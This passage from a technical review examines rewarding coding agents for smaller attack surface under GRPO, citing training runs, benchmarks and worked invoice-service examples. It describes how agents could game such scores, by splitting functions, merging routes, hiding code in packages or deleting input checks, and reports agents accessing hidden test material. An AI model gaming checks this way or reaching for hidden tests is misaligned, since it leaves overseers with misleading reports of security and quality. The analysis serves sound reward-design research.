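| 40% shorter | Safe | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Empty | Safe | 0 | −3.0 |

An empty program now scores worst, but a safe program that is 40% shorter than the original also scores below a vulnerable one of the original length. If patch B's debug route took up 40% of the program, keeping it would score higher than removing it, even if the judge flagged it as a fault.

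Wu, Du and colleagues trained three models and tested them on CWEval, which runs tests for both function and security, and on CyberSecEval, which uses a rule-based detector. The combined score in the table gives each secure program credit for the share of functional tests it passes.

| Model | CWEval: secure | CWEval: function | CWEval: combined | CyberSecEval: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% | 19.0% → 18.1% | 64.5% → 73.6% |
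| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1% → 56.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% | 62.4% → 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% | 61.5% → 69.4% |

The published improvement of about 10% in the combined score is relative. Averaged over both benchmarks, the score rose by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. All three models clearly improved on the rule-based detector. On the tests, the largest model's combined score rose by only 1.4 points, and CodeLlama's fell by 0.9. Success on general programming tasks mostly stayed level or improved. For example, the 7B Qwen model went from 79.9% to 82.7% on HumanEval+, a standard set of short problems.

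These gains are modest, but unlike REAL's, they come from measures that were not part of the reward. SecCoderX also avoided the losses that Wu, Du and colleagues found with earlier methods. With ProSec, for example, the 7B Qwen model scored about as well for security on CyberSecEval, at 69.3%, but its usefulness score fell from 54.3% to 25.7%.

The team then removed parts of the reward one at a time. The average share of secure programs was 47.6% for the untrained 7B model and 54.0% with the full reward. Without the security score, it was 48.1%. Without the length score, it was 48.3%, so the judge's verdicts did little without it. Wu, Du and colleagues suspect that the length score keeps the model trying small fixes to its original program. Removing the similarity score made the code slightly more secure but lowered its function score by 5.6 points.

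### Which gains survived retesting

Kadam retested methods from the review under the same conditions. One was a reward modeled on REAL, which required a program to pass its tests and have no analyser findings. Kadam used it with GRPO to train two versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

For comparison, Kadam used best-of-n, which needs no training. The untrained model writes several programs, a script drops those that fail the examples in the task description, and an analyser picks the remaining program with the fewest and least serious findings. The trained models got the same number of attempts and the same selection, so any remaining difference comes from training.

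With four attempts each, the trained models had fewer analyser findings than best-of-n. But neither did measurably better on CWEval or on BaxBench, which attacks finished web services with working exploits. The margins of error were about 7 to 8 points on CWEval and 4 on BaxBench, so the training could still have had a small effect.

The effect on task success depended on the model and the benchmark. On HumanEval+, the 31-billion-parameter model's score fell from 96.1% to 88.3%, while the 26-billion-parameter model's rose from 89.2% to 92.9%. On contest problems published after both models' training data ended, neither score changed measurably. The models had probably seen the older HumanEval+ tasks in training, so the results on the newer problems are more reliable.

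Kadam also compared 66 published methods on the 31-billion-parameter model. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 led to fewer CyberSecEval detections than best-of-n, but only 6 produced more code that both worked and was secure on CWEval, none by more than the margin of error. This shows the same gap between passing a detector and resisting an attack, though it is weaker evidence about rewards than the Gemma training runs because most of the 29 methods don't involve reinforcement learning.

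Part of that gap comes from how researchers measure success. Kadam notes that REAL used the same tool to give the reward and score the result, and that CodeUltraFeedback used the same GPT-3.5 judge to label the training data and measure the gains. Stronger studies require code to pass tests and score it with a separate tool, but Kadam found that few studies do both. One estimate in the review is that static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs they rated secure didn't work.

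*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts an analyser's finding as solved only if the warning is gone and the program both works and is secure according to tests, exploits or a separate judge. Deleting the function that triggered a warning therefore doesn't count as a solution if the task needed that function.

A security reward still has plenty to improve. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, each of the leading models that Kadam tested had a pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. REAL and SecCoderX used much smaller models and short tasks, so their results don't show how well a security reward would work on agents like these.

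### Known faults and exposure

A vulnerability reward depends on whether the checker detects a fault in the code the model has written, while an attack surface reward would depend on how much of the program an attacker can reach, whether or not that part has a known fault.

Suppose the agent building the invoice service adds an unrequested second route that converts invoices to another file format. The route requires a sign-in, checks who owns the invoice and passes its input to the database safely. A vulnerability checker finds nothing wrong, so the patch earns the full reward. If someone later discovers a flaw in the conversion code, any customer may be able to exploit it. An attack surface penalty would have given the agent a reason to leave the route out, without anyone having to predict the flaw. Howard made the same argument about the PCT bug.

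Suppose the download route the customer did ask for has an SQL injection flaw. REAL's analyser checks for this kind of flaw. An attack surface measure would give the vulnerable and safe versions the same score, because both have the same route, open to the same people.

Missing permission checks are harder for both methods to detect. REAL's list of faults includes missing authorization, but a checker can detect it only if it can determine who should be allowed to see what. Counting routes can't reveal a missing ownership check in patch A. A vulnerability checker would find only a route that returns a file to a signed-in user, which is correct for a public price list but a serious leak for an invoice.

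## How could attack surface enter a reward or an evaluation?

No published training run appears to have penalized an agent for the attack surface of the code it writes. The closest runs either penalize an agent for using more access than its task needs, or score its code on quality or against written rules. How to reward a smaller attack surface is therefore still a design question, though part of the answer follows from these runs and the arithmetic of GRPO.

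### The nearest training runs

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks that involve shell commands and outside tools. They rated every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reading secrets and reaching outside the environment. Each task came with the highest ratings it could justify, and the penalty covered only what went beyond them:

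excess = max(authority used − authority the task justifies, 0)

Completing the task was worth 0.60, and the penalty for excess had a weight of 0.20. An attempt lost points for requesting unjustified access even if the environment blocked the request.

On 500 held-out tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of that gain came from solving more tasks. Overall success rose from 68.9% to 99.3%, while successes that used excess authority fell from 4.6% of attempts to 0.8%. Tu and Tu didn't vary the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. The restraint did not automatically transfer to ToolPrivBench, a benchmark from another team, where the model used needlessly powerful tools in 45.2% of cases before training and 45.0% after. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modeled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%.

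*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench and trained models with a simpler reward. An attempt earned 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools, 0.3 for turning to a high-privilege tool only after trying all the others, and −1 for turning to one sooner. Most other attempts earned 0.1. After supervised training and then GRPO with this reward, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool needlessly in 27.0% of cases, down from 64.9%. Completing a task by turning to a high-privilege tool too soon scores below a failure, which is defensible only because low-privilege tools were enough for every task.

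Yang and colleagues also tested a general safety method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's needless use of high-privilege tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This suggests that the reward needs a separate term for avoiding unnecessary access.

Both runs concern what the agent does rather than what its code exposes. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) scored the code itself in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*. Half of their reward was a quality score that covered many things, including cyclomatic complexity, unused imports and packages with known vulnerabilities. With the quality score included, one model's test pass rate rose from 56.7% to 69.0%, another's barely changed, and the smallest model's fell from 30.5% to 21.7%. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written which code preferred the code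 from quality-score training in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Robeyns and Aitchison didn't test the parts of the score separately, so the results provide little evidence about dependencies.

*TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write configuration files for cloud infrastructure. These files can determine which machines accept connections. A file that passes a simulated deployment earns a reward of 1 plus the share of the task's written rules that it satisfies. This is probably the closest of the four to an attack surface reward, but a language model wrote the rules to cover what each request specified, so an unrequested open port might not break any of them.

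### Scoring the invoice patches

If we keep the invoice service's earlier privilege and access values but count each route's handler only once to keep the numbers small, the damage-effort ratio is 3/3 = 1 for the download route and 3/1 = 3 for the debug route. Patch A increases the attack surface by 1 and patch B by 1 + 3 = 4.

A simple reward would be:

reward = 1 − 0.05 × increase, if the patch passes the tests

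reward = 0, if it fails

Patch A earns 0.95, patch B earns 0.80 and a failing patch earns 0. These rewards favor patch A slightly over patch B, and both strongly over a failing patch. GRPO can greatly change those proportions when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantages for groups of four attempts, with and without the division.

| Group | Weight | A, divided | B, divided | Failure, divided | A, undivided | B, undivided | Failure, undivided |
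|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.05 | +1.00 | −1.00 | n/a | +0.075 | −0.075 | n/a |
| A, A, B, B | 0.01 | +1.00 | −1.00 | n/a | +0.015 | −0.015 | n/a |
| A, A, B, failure | 0.05 | +0.70 | +0.32 | −1.71 | +0.275 | +0.125 | −0.675 |
| A, A, B, failure | 0.01 | +0.60 | +0.53 | −1.73 | +0.255 | +0.225 | −0.735 |

(The standard deviation here divides by the number of attempts. Some training software divides by one less, which gives ±0.87 in the first two rows.)

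When one of the four attempts fails, a weight of 0.01 keeps the penalty's effect small, and training hardly distinguishes patch B from patch A. When all four pass, the weight cancels out, as it did in Ke and colleagues' edit-size reward, so choosing a small weight no longer limits the penalty's effect. The model would learn nothing from such groups if the reward depended only on tests. With the penalty, it learns only about attack surface from them, and a capable agent will produce many of these groups.

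*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case where this arithmetic ruined training. The reward included a small extra term tied to the agent's predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, that term supplied most of the difference in reward, and the division magnified it. Training collapsed at all three weights tested. The largest advantages were similar (7.3, 9.1 and 7.2) even though the weights covered a tenfold range.

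The division also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose all four attempts are sound versions of patch A, but one checks the sign-in inside the handler, so the tool treats its route as open to everyone and scores an increase of 3. That attempt would get a reward of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the others, and its advantage would be −1.73, about the same as for a failing patch. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives more generally that GRPO's updates become noisier as the rewards within a group become more alike.

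A training team could reduce such errors by requesting each new route without signing in and recording whether the service refuses. It could also leave doubtful cases out of the penalty. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. Their security reward deducted points only if a fixed rule detected a violation while the program ran, because false alarms would repeatedly penalize correct code.

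### Keeping the weight meaningful

The simplest remedy is to drop the division, as Tu and Tu did using a variant called Dr. GRPO. Patch A then leads patch B by 0.15 at a weight of 0.05 and by 0.03 at a weight of 0.01, whether or not another attempt fails. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when a learned model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when the scores were sparse and reliable.

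Dropping the division can also make a secondary reward too weak to learn from. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model produced the right format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, and its calls were about as accurate either way. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues more generally for keeping the division, because it adapts the size of each training step to the task.

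The method in *GDPO* normalizes each reward separately before combining them, and it reached 81% on format with higher accuracy than either alternative. If a team applied the weight after normalization, attack surface would contribute ±0.05 or ±0.01, instead of ±1, to the advantages in the group of two A and two B patches. The weight would again control how much attack surface counts relative to the tests. This seems the most promising option, although nobody has tried it with an attack surface term.

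### Four ways to combine tests and attack surface

The reward above applies the penalty only to passing patches. A designer could instead subtract it from every attempt, limit the increase in attack surface, or use the penalty only to break ties. The table compares these options for four patches. The broken patch adds the download route but fails the tests, and the empty patch changes nothing.

| Method | Patch A | Patch B | Broken patch | Empty patch |
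|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Penalty only on passing patches | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 1 on each patch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie-break | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum is the easiest reward to write, but it ranks an empty patch above a real attempt that fails. In a group of two broken patches and two empty ones, GRPO with division by the standard deviation would give the broken patches an advantage of −1 and the empty ones +1. On tasks that the agent can't yet solve, it would learn to do nothing. The other terms in the sum can also outweigh the tests. Robeyns and Aitchison's reward gives 0.70 to a program that fails every test but has no other faults, and about 0.58 to one that passes every test but has one high-severity fault.

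Penalizing only passing patches removes the reward for doing nothing, since a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. Ke and colleagues' edit-size reward has this form and turns the penalty off when too many attempts fail. An attack surface version would also need a cap, because at a weight of 0.05, a working patch that increases the attack surface by more than 20 would otherwise score below a failed one.

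With a limit, the designer chooses how much attack surface is acceptable instead of how heavily to penalize it. Constrained reinforcement learning usually applies the limit to an average. Training maximizes task success minus λ times the excess, raises λ while the average excess is above the limit, and lowers it otherwise. The designer doesn't have to guess the weight in advance, but a serious case can go unnoticed in the average. With a limit of 0.3, one patch in ten can add a debug route with a ratio of 3. GRPO's division also weakens this method, because it cancels λ in groups where every patch passes, just as it cancels a fixed weight.

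A limit on each patch prevents that averaging, but it gives patch B the same reward as code that doesn't work. It also gives the agent no reason to go below the limit, so it works well only if someone has set the right limit for each task.

A tie-break compares attack surface only among attempts with the same test results. It protects task success best, since no reduction in attack surface can make up for a failed test. But if the reward counts the share of tests passed, a patch that passes 100 of 100 tests and opens an administration page to everyone beats one that passes 99 and opens nothing. With the division in place, a tie-break in an all-passing group is as strong as any other penalty.

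No experiment has compared the four options, but a capped penalty on passing patches looks like the best starting point. It can't reward an empty patch, it distinguishes a slightly larger attack surface from a much larger one, and a similar reward has worked for edit size.

### How much attack surface does the task require?

Patch A loses 0.05 for adding a route that the customer requested. One lost twentieth does little harm, but some tasks require much more. A correct patch that adds 25 signed-in routes to a new service would earn 1 − 0.05 × 25 = −0.25, less than a failure. The penalty should therefore cover only the increase beyond what the task requires:

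excess = max(increase − required increase, 0)

If the required increase is 1, patch A earns 1.00 and patch B earns 0.85. Subtracting this allowance makes no difference to GRPO when every attempt in a group passes and none falls below the required amount, because the gaps between attempts stay the same. The allowance matters when some attempts fail, because it keeps the reward for a correct patch on a large task well above the reward for a failure.

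The allowance also matters when a patch omits something the task requires. Suppose the customer asked for downloads of invoices and credit notes, but the tests cover only invoices. A patch that omits the credit notes increases the attack surface by 1, and a complete patch increases it by 2. The incomplete patch scores higher under the original penalty, but with an allowance of 2 and no credit for going below it, the two patches tie.

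The developer's patch is a convenient source for the allowance because many training tasks come from real projects that include one, and the training system can measure it once and reuse the result. But if the developer reached the same goal by extending an existing route, a reasonable new route would look like excess. Developers also add things they don't need, so their patches reflect ordinary practice rather than the minimum.

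Tests are a poor substitute for that standard. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes one permission at a time from an agent's instructions and checks whether the task's tests still pass. If the same procedure were applied to the routes in a patch, it would identify the debug route as unneeded, but also the credit note route. Relying on tests also made some of the developers' own code look unneeded when Goel and colleagues reverted it block by block.

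Comparing an attempt with the others in its group requires no developer's patch, so it would work on invented tasks. But GRPO already does this when it subtracts the group's mean reward, so first subtracting the group's average or lowest increase in attack surface adds nothing when every attempt passes. The comparison also misses shared habits, because if all the attempts contain the debug route, none of them looks excessive. In very small groups, it loses the size of the difference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two attempts, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only which reward was higher.

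A written specification could state exactly what the patch may expose. For the invoice task, it might allow one download route for signed-in users and no new ports or packages. The specification would catch a patch that omits the credit note route and adds a signed-in debug route of equal weight, which a total would miss. Tu and Tu's tasks had such specifications for the agent's actions, and Jana and colleagues show that a language model can write rules for many tasks. From 89,843 configurations, it produced 63,576 sets of rules that the matching configuration satisfied. But a match with an existing configuration doesn't show that the rules forbid the right things.

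Ordinary users won't supply these specifications. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that they rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent must infer the scope of the task. A training team could write specifications for a few hundred tasks where attack surface matters most, such as building a web service, and use developers' patches for the rest. Comparing the specifications with developers' patches for the same tasks would also show how often the patches give the wrong allowance.

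### Evaluating agents without training on the measure

A team can measure attack surface without putting it in a reward. It can give several agents the same tasks and report three results for each: task success, the change in attack surface compared with the developer's patch, and the outcome of security tests. The invoice example shows what each result adds if we suppose patch A is the developer's.

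| Patch | Task tests | Attack surface compared with the developer's | Attempt to open another customer's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0 | Refused |
| B | Pass | +3 | Refused |
| A without the ownership check | Pass | 0 | Succeeds |
| Empty | Fail | −1 | Refused |

Each of the three flawed patches fails on a different measure, and a single combined score could hide a bad result on one measure behind a good result on another.

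The report should compare attack surface on tasks that all the agents solved. Otherwise an agent that solves only easy tasks will seem restrained, because those tasks needed few additions. With separate figures for functions, channels, stored data and dependencies, nobody has to decide how many routes count as much as one open port. An average could hide a few serious cases, so the report should also give the share of patches that exceed the developer's attack surface and list what each one added. A reviewer can check an entry such as "debug route, no sign-in" much more easily than a total. Goel and colleagues already recommend publishing the share of needed code alongside task success, and attack surface would fit in the same report.

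*Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which runs coding agents under limits on network access, files and privileges, and compares their success with an unrestricted run. As a further test, an evaluator could run the finished program under similar limits, allowing only what the specification permits. If the invoice service stops working when it has only its permitted port and files, it depends on something outside the specification. This test wouldn't detect the debug route, which uses the same port as everything else.

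### When reporting becomes pressure

If a measure appears only in a report, its mistakes don't affect what the agent learns. Jana and colleagues left the security scanner Checkov out of the reward and used it only to score the results. On one benchmark, the share of checks that their larger model's files passed rose from 58.9% to 65.0% after supervised training and to 69.3% after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of improvement than the same gain on a rewarded measure would be.

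That protection ends once the score influences the code or the choice of model, even if the score is never used in a training reward. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs over five rounds, using feedback from one of four security checkers. They also ran separate security and functional tests that neither the model nor the checkers had access to.

| Source of feedback | Change in programs the checker rated secure | Change in programs that passed the hidden tests |
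|---|---|---|
| Running attacks and judging what the program did | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Attack tests with answers written by a model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With two of the four checkers, the reported security improved even though the programs didn't, and this happened without any change to the model's weights. An agent that can run an attack surface counter before submitting its patch would be under similar pressure, so a team that gives agents such a tool needs to report a different measure.

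Choosing between models creates weaker pressure of the same kind. Tu and Tu ran their training three times and kept the best of the resulting models, which scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% on a set of 206 tasks. Those tasks were also among the 500 in the final evaluation, so the headline figure of 98.5% comes from a model chosen for its performance on some of the same tasks. A public leaderboard can have this effect on a larger scale if developers release whichever version ranks highest. Keeping some tasks and one measure of attack surface out of every such decision would preserve an independent check.

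## How could an agent lower the score without lowering the risk?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If two patches pass the same tests, GRPO reinforces the one with the lower complexity score, whether the agent removed a needless branch or only moved it somewhere the score doesn't cover.

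Each of the main candidates for a penalty has a weakness of this kind.

| Score | Change that lowers it | What stays the same | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity per function | Splitting one function into several | The program's branches | Observed in agents that saw complexity reports |
| Lines of code | Calling a package instead | The work the program does | Inferred from the formula |
| Entry points | Merging routes into one that accepts an action name | What visitors can do | Inferred from the formula |
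| Diff size and complexity | Leaving out input validation | The results of ordinary tests | Observed in a debloating tool, inferred for agents |

### Splitting a function

The invoice download function has a cyclomatic complexity of 3. An agent could divide it like this:

```python
def download_invoice(user, invoice):
    if user is None:
        return "Sign in first", 401
    return send_if_owner(user, invoice)

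def send_if_owner(user, invoice):
    if invoice.owner != user.id:
        return "Not your invoice", 403
    return send_file(invoice.path)
```

Each function now scores 2, although a visitor still goes through the same two checks in the same order. The total rises from 3 to 4 because every function starts at 1. A penalty on the most complex function therefore favors the split, and a penalty on the total discourages it, though the split makes no difference to an attacker.

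Splitting functions is often good practice, since short functions are easier to test. That makes it hard to tell from the score alone whether an agent has improved the code.

### What agents did with complexity reports

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested how agents respond to complexity figures while they work. After each turn that changed code, a tool measured the functions the agent had edited and added a short report to the agent's context. The complexity report listed edited functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, with a request to bring them under the limit. The coverage report listed edited functions with new or changed lines that the agent's own tests never ran.

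The experiment had five groups of agents. One got no messages, one got general instructions without measurements, and the other three got the same instructions plus the complexity report, the coverage report or both. The instructions asked for simpler nesting and clearly named helper functions, and told agents not to create meaningless helpers, delete required behavior or weaken tests. Comparing each group that got a report with the instructions-only group shows what the reports added beyond the instructions.

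Four models worked on three sets of Python tasks. The study used 25 libraries from Commit0, each of which an agent had to rebuild from its specification. It also used 35 problems from SlopCodeBench, in which the agent had to extend its own program through three to eight successive specifications, and 35 tasks from SWE-EVO, in which the agent had to update one of six published projects. Tests hidden from the agents measured whether the code worked.

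The main measure of structure was "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions scoring above 10:

E = (sum of c√n over functions with c > 10) / (sum of c√n over all functions)

Here c is a function's cyclomatic complexity and n is its number of lines, excluding blank lines and comments. Suppose only one function in a program scores above 10. It has 11 branches, so it scores 12. Splitting it into two functions that score 6 and 7 reduces E to zero but keeps all 11 branches.

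The next table compares the reports with instructions alone. All changes are in percentage points.

| Tasks and model | Erosion, instructions only | Change in erosion, complexity report | Change in hidden tests passed, complexity report | Change in hidden tests passed, both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.1% | −12.3 | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| Commit0, GLM-5.3 Flash | 23.1% | −12.0 | +1.4 | +4.7 |
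| Commit0, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.2% | −7.0 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Commit0, GPT-6 Luna | 31.1% | −26.6 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.0% | −42.8 | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.0% | −52.9 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| SlopCodeBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.6% | −4.5 | +1.5 | −5.8 |
| SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna | 69.6% | −69.2 | 0.0 | −2.8 |

All eight reductions in erosion are statistically significant, and on SlopCodeBench almost no complex functions remained. None of the changes in correctness is significant, but the margins of error are wide. Haiku's change of −5.8, for example, could be anything from −15.9 to +4.3.

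Sending both reports may have slightly lowered scores on SlopCodeBench. The average effect across the four models was −1.7 points, with an interval that just includes zero. When Chapados and colleagues counted missing results as zero, the effect was −4.0 points and significant. Sending only the complexity report caused no such loss, with an average effect of +0.3 points.

The effect was much smaller on SWE-EVO, where agents edited existing, human-written projects. The complexity report lowered erosion there by an average of about 0.4 points, from a starting level of 33.0%, and the result was significant for only two of the four models. Existing code still made up most of each project, so the agent had less to change. Everyday repository work is more like editing these projects than building a library from scratch.

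For Haiku on SlopCodeBench, plain instructions alone cut erosion by 38.3 points, and adding the complexity report cut it by only another 4.5. The coverage report on its own raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by an average of 5.7 points, so asking agents to improve coverage made another measure worse.

The models in these experiments received the reports only as feedback, with no training or reward based on them, and the instructions warned against the obvious ways of gaming them. In reinforcement learning, the model would make thousands of attempts, and training would favor whatever lowered the score, including adding meaningless helpers, as long as the code still passed the tests. A good response to feedback doesn't predict a good response to a reward. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for cognitive complexity to the reward, the repairs came out more complex than without the penalty.

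### Complexity moved or removed

Chapados and colleagues checked how much of the improvement came from splitting. They measured erosion again after treating each function with a single caller as part of that caller. They also counted the branches in the whole program, which splitting doesn't change. These are the results for the complexity report, again compared with instructions alone:

| Tasks and model | Change in erosion, as measured | Change in erosion, helpers put back | Branches in the program |
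|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −13.4 | −2.3 | +1% |
| Commit0, GLM | −12.4 | −2.9 | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | −6.5 | −1.1 | +4% |
| Commit0, Luna | −26.8 | −7.5 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −42.4 | −4.4 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −52.7 | −7.6 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −4.3 | −2.9 | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −69.2 | −6.3 | −14% |

On Commit0, three of the four models mostly moved complexity into helper functions. Their programs had about as many branches as before, and most of the improvement disappears when the helpers are merged back into the functions that call them. On SlopCodeBench, splitting functions still accounts for most of the fall in erosion, but three models also removed about a seventh of their branches.

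The check is rough. It also includes helpers that the libraries' original authors wrote or that agents wrote under instructions alone, so it can't isolate the report's effect. The splits weren't necessarily bad code. Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions from DeepSeek and GLM, and in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into named parts that a developer could test separately.

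For security, the branches that disappeared matter more than the ones that moved. Some were presumably duplicates or needless special cases, but others could have been input checks that no hidden test covers. Nobody sorted the removed branches by purpose or looked for vulnerabilities, so the drop of one seventh could reflect better or worse security.

A training team can defend against splitting by counting branches across the whole program or by merging single-use helpers back into their callers before measuring. However, the total number of branches grows with the number of features an agent completes, so penalizing it favors unfinished work. Merging helpers removes the credit for sensible splits as well as pointless ones.

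### When the reward only teaches brevity

Complexity, diff size and the number of scanner findings all tend to rise as code gets longer. An agent could lower all three by writing less code, and a training team might then think it had taught several good habits when it had only taught the agent to be brief.

These measures tend to move together. In one comparison cited in Kadam's review, agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. Both measures also rose in most runs as agents extended their own programs. But another study in the review found that language models tend to write code that is shorter than the reference solutions and also more complicated.

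Reward design has already gone wrong in the other direction, by encouraging longer output. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Kadam describes, found that gains from training on human preferences came largely from longer responses. Adding length was an easy way to raise a reward that was supposed to capture quality. Kadam points out that this work didn't examine code quality directly, so the parallel with a penalty on code is an inference.

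The complexity experiment contains a possible example. When Haiku received both reports on SlopCodeBench, its programs had 18% fewer branches than with instructions alone, but they also had 19% fewer lines, so the code was no simpler line for line. The shorter programs may still be an improvement if the missing code was unnecessary, but the branch count can't show whether it was.

Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can then improve its score by adding lines. With the complexity report, DeepSeek's Commit0 programs had 1% more branches and 3% more lines, but their average density fell by 7.8 branches per thousand lines.

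A better safeguard is to train a second model with a penalty on length alone. If the model trained to reduce attack surface writes code that is no more secure than the second model's, the attack surface measure has added nothing. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Comparing patches of similar length for the same task takes less compute, though there may not be many such pairs.

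### Moving code into a package

Suppose an agent has written a 40-line function that converts an invoice to a spreadsheet. It can replace the whole function with this:

```python
from invoice_tools import to_csv

def export_invoice(invoice):
    return to_csv(invoice.path)
```

The project is now 37 lines shorter and has fewer branches, but the conversion still runs with the same privileges on the same input. The package may also contain thousands of lines that the project never uses. Outside packages were an especially large source of unused code in the PHP applications that Amin Azad and colleagues debloated.

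No study has reported an agent replacing its own code with a package to reduce a line count. That possibility is inferred from how the count works, and so is the reverse. If a reward penalizes dependencies but not lines, an agent can copy a package's source into the project. This lowers the dependency count, but the copied code no longer receives the package's security updates.

Counting dependencies and lines together removes the advantage of both tricks. Counting the code the program can reach, wherever it is stored, is more accurate. If `to_csv` and everything it calls total 900 lines, the patch adds about 900 reachable lines instead of saving 37.

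To count reachable code, the measuring tool has to build a call graph of the project and all its packages for every attempt, which is slow in a large repository and unreliable in a language like Python. The count also penalizes good decisions. A widely used encryption library has far more reachable code than the 30 lines an agent could write to replace it, but most security engineers would strongly object to the replacement. A training team could exempt an approved list of packages, but would have to keep the list up to date.

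### Merging several routes into one

Say the invoice service has three routes. Signed-in customers can download an invoice or convert it, and anyone can check its status. An agent could merge them:

```python
ACTIONS = {"download": download, "convert": convert, "status": status}

@app.route("/invoices/<int:number>/<action>")
def invoice_action(number, action):
    return ACTIONS[action](number)
```

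An agent could merge three routes into one, which lowers the number of routes but lets visitors do everything they could do before. The merged version may be slightly riskier. Many web services attach the sign-in rule to the route, but here the code for each action has to check that the visitor is signed in, and somebody might later add an action without that check.

This case is also inferred, but Howard warned in 2003 that developers could skew his figures by putting several features behind a single counted point.

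Weighting by privilege and access limits the gain. With the values from the earlier examples, the three separate routes score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The merged route is open to anyone, so it scores 3, which is still a 40% reduction for no real change. If the tool also counts the functions behind the route, which are indirect entry points under Manadhata and Wing's definition, the merged version scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. That is higher than the original 5, so the agent has no reason to merge the routes.

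To do this, the tool has to determine which functions a table like `ACTIONS` can call. When it can't, it must either miss some of them or count them all as reachable, which can penalize code that no visitor can run. The choice of weights is another drawback, because it can determine which of two similar patches scores better.

Weights also give an agent a new way to game the score. It could lower a route's score by requiring a sign-in while letting anyone open an account without approval. The tool would record the route as protected, although the sign-in would barely slow an attacker down.

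### Leaving out the check

Customers can upload a logo to print on their invoices. A careful version of the function looks like this:

```python
def save_logo(upload):
    if upload.size > MAX_BYTES:
        return "File too large", 413
    if upload.type not in {"image/png", "image/jpeg"}:
        return "Unsupported file", 415
    return store(upload)
```

Removing the two checks shortens the function from six lines to two and lowers its cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 1 and its cognitive complexity from 2 to 0. A test that uploads a small PNG still passes, but an attacker can now fill the disk or store a file type that the service was not meant to accept.

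Leaving out a check is probably the most dangerous of the four failures, because it lowers almost every size-based score at once. It reduces the function's complexity, the total complexity, the line count and the size of the diff. Splitting a function, by contrast, lowers the complexity of each part but raises the total.

An agent could lower the score by deleting security checks, as the debloating tool CHISEL did when it removed old security fixes that no test covered. A coding agent may be less likely than CHISEL to drop a check, but no published study has tested whether training for small or simple code makes agents leave out validation.

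Held-out security tests are the most direct defense. For the logo function, one test would send an oversized file and another a file of the wrong type, and the function should reject both. The agent must not see these tests. If the training team uses some of them in the reward, it should keep others for the final evaluation.

The main drawback of security tests is the work of writing them. Wu and colleagues needed experts to rewrite many existing tests because insecure solutions could pass them. Running tests also takes time. On SlopCodeBench, rerunning the agent's own tests after each measured turn took a median of 33% to 44% as long as the model's own work. Computing a reward would take less time because the tests run only once per attempt, but attacks on a running web service can be slower than ordinary tests.

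Keeping tests hidden also requires care. Chapados and colleagues excluded 36 Commit0 runs in which agents had accessed hidden material or finished library code. On the other two sets of tasks, operating-system isolation blocked every attempt.

### How readily agents exploit a score

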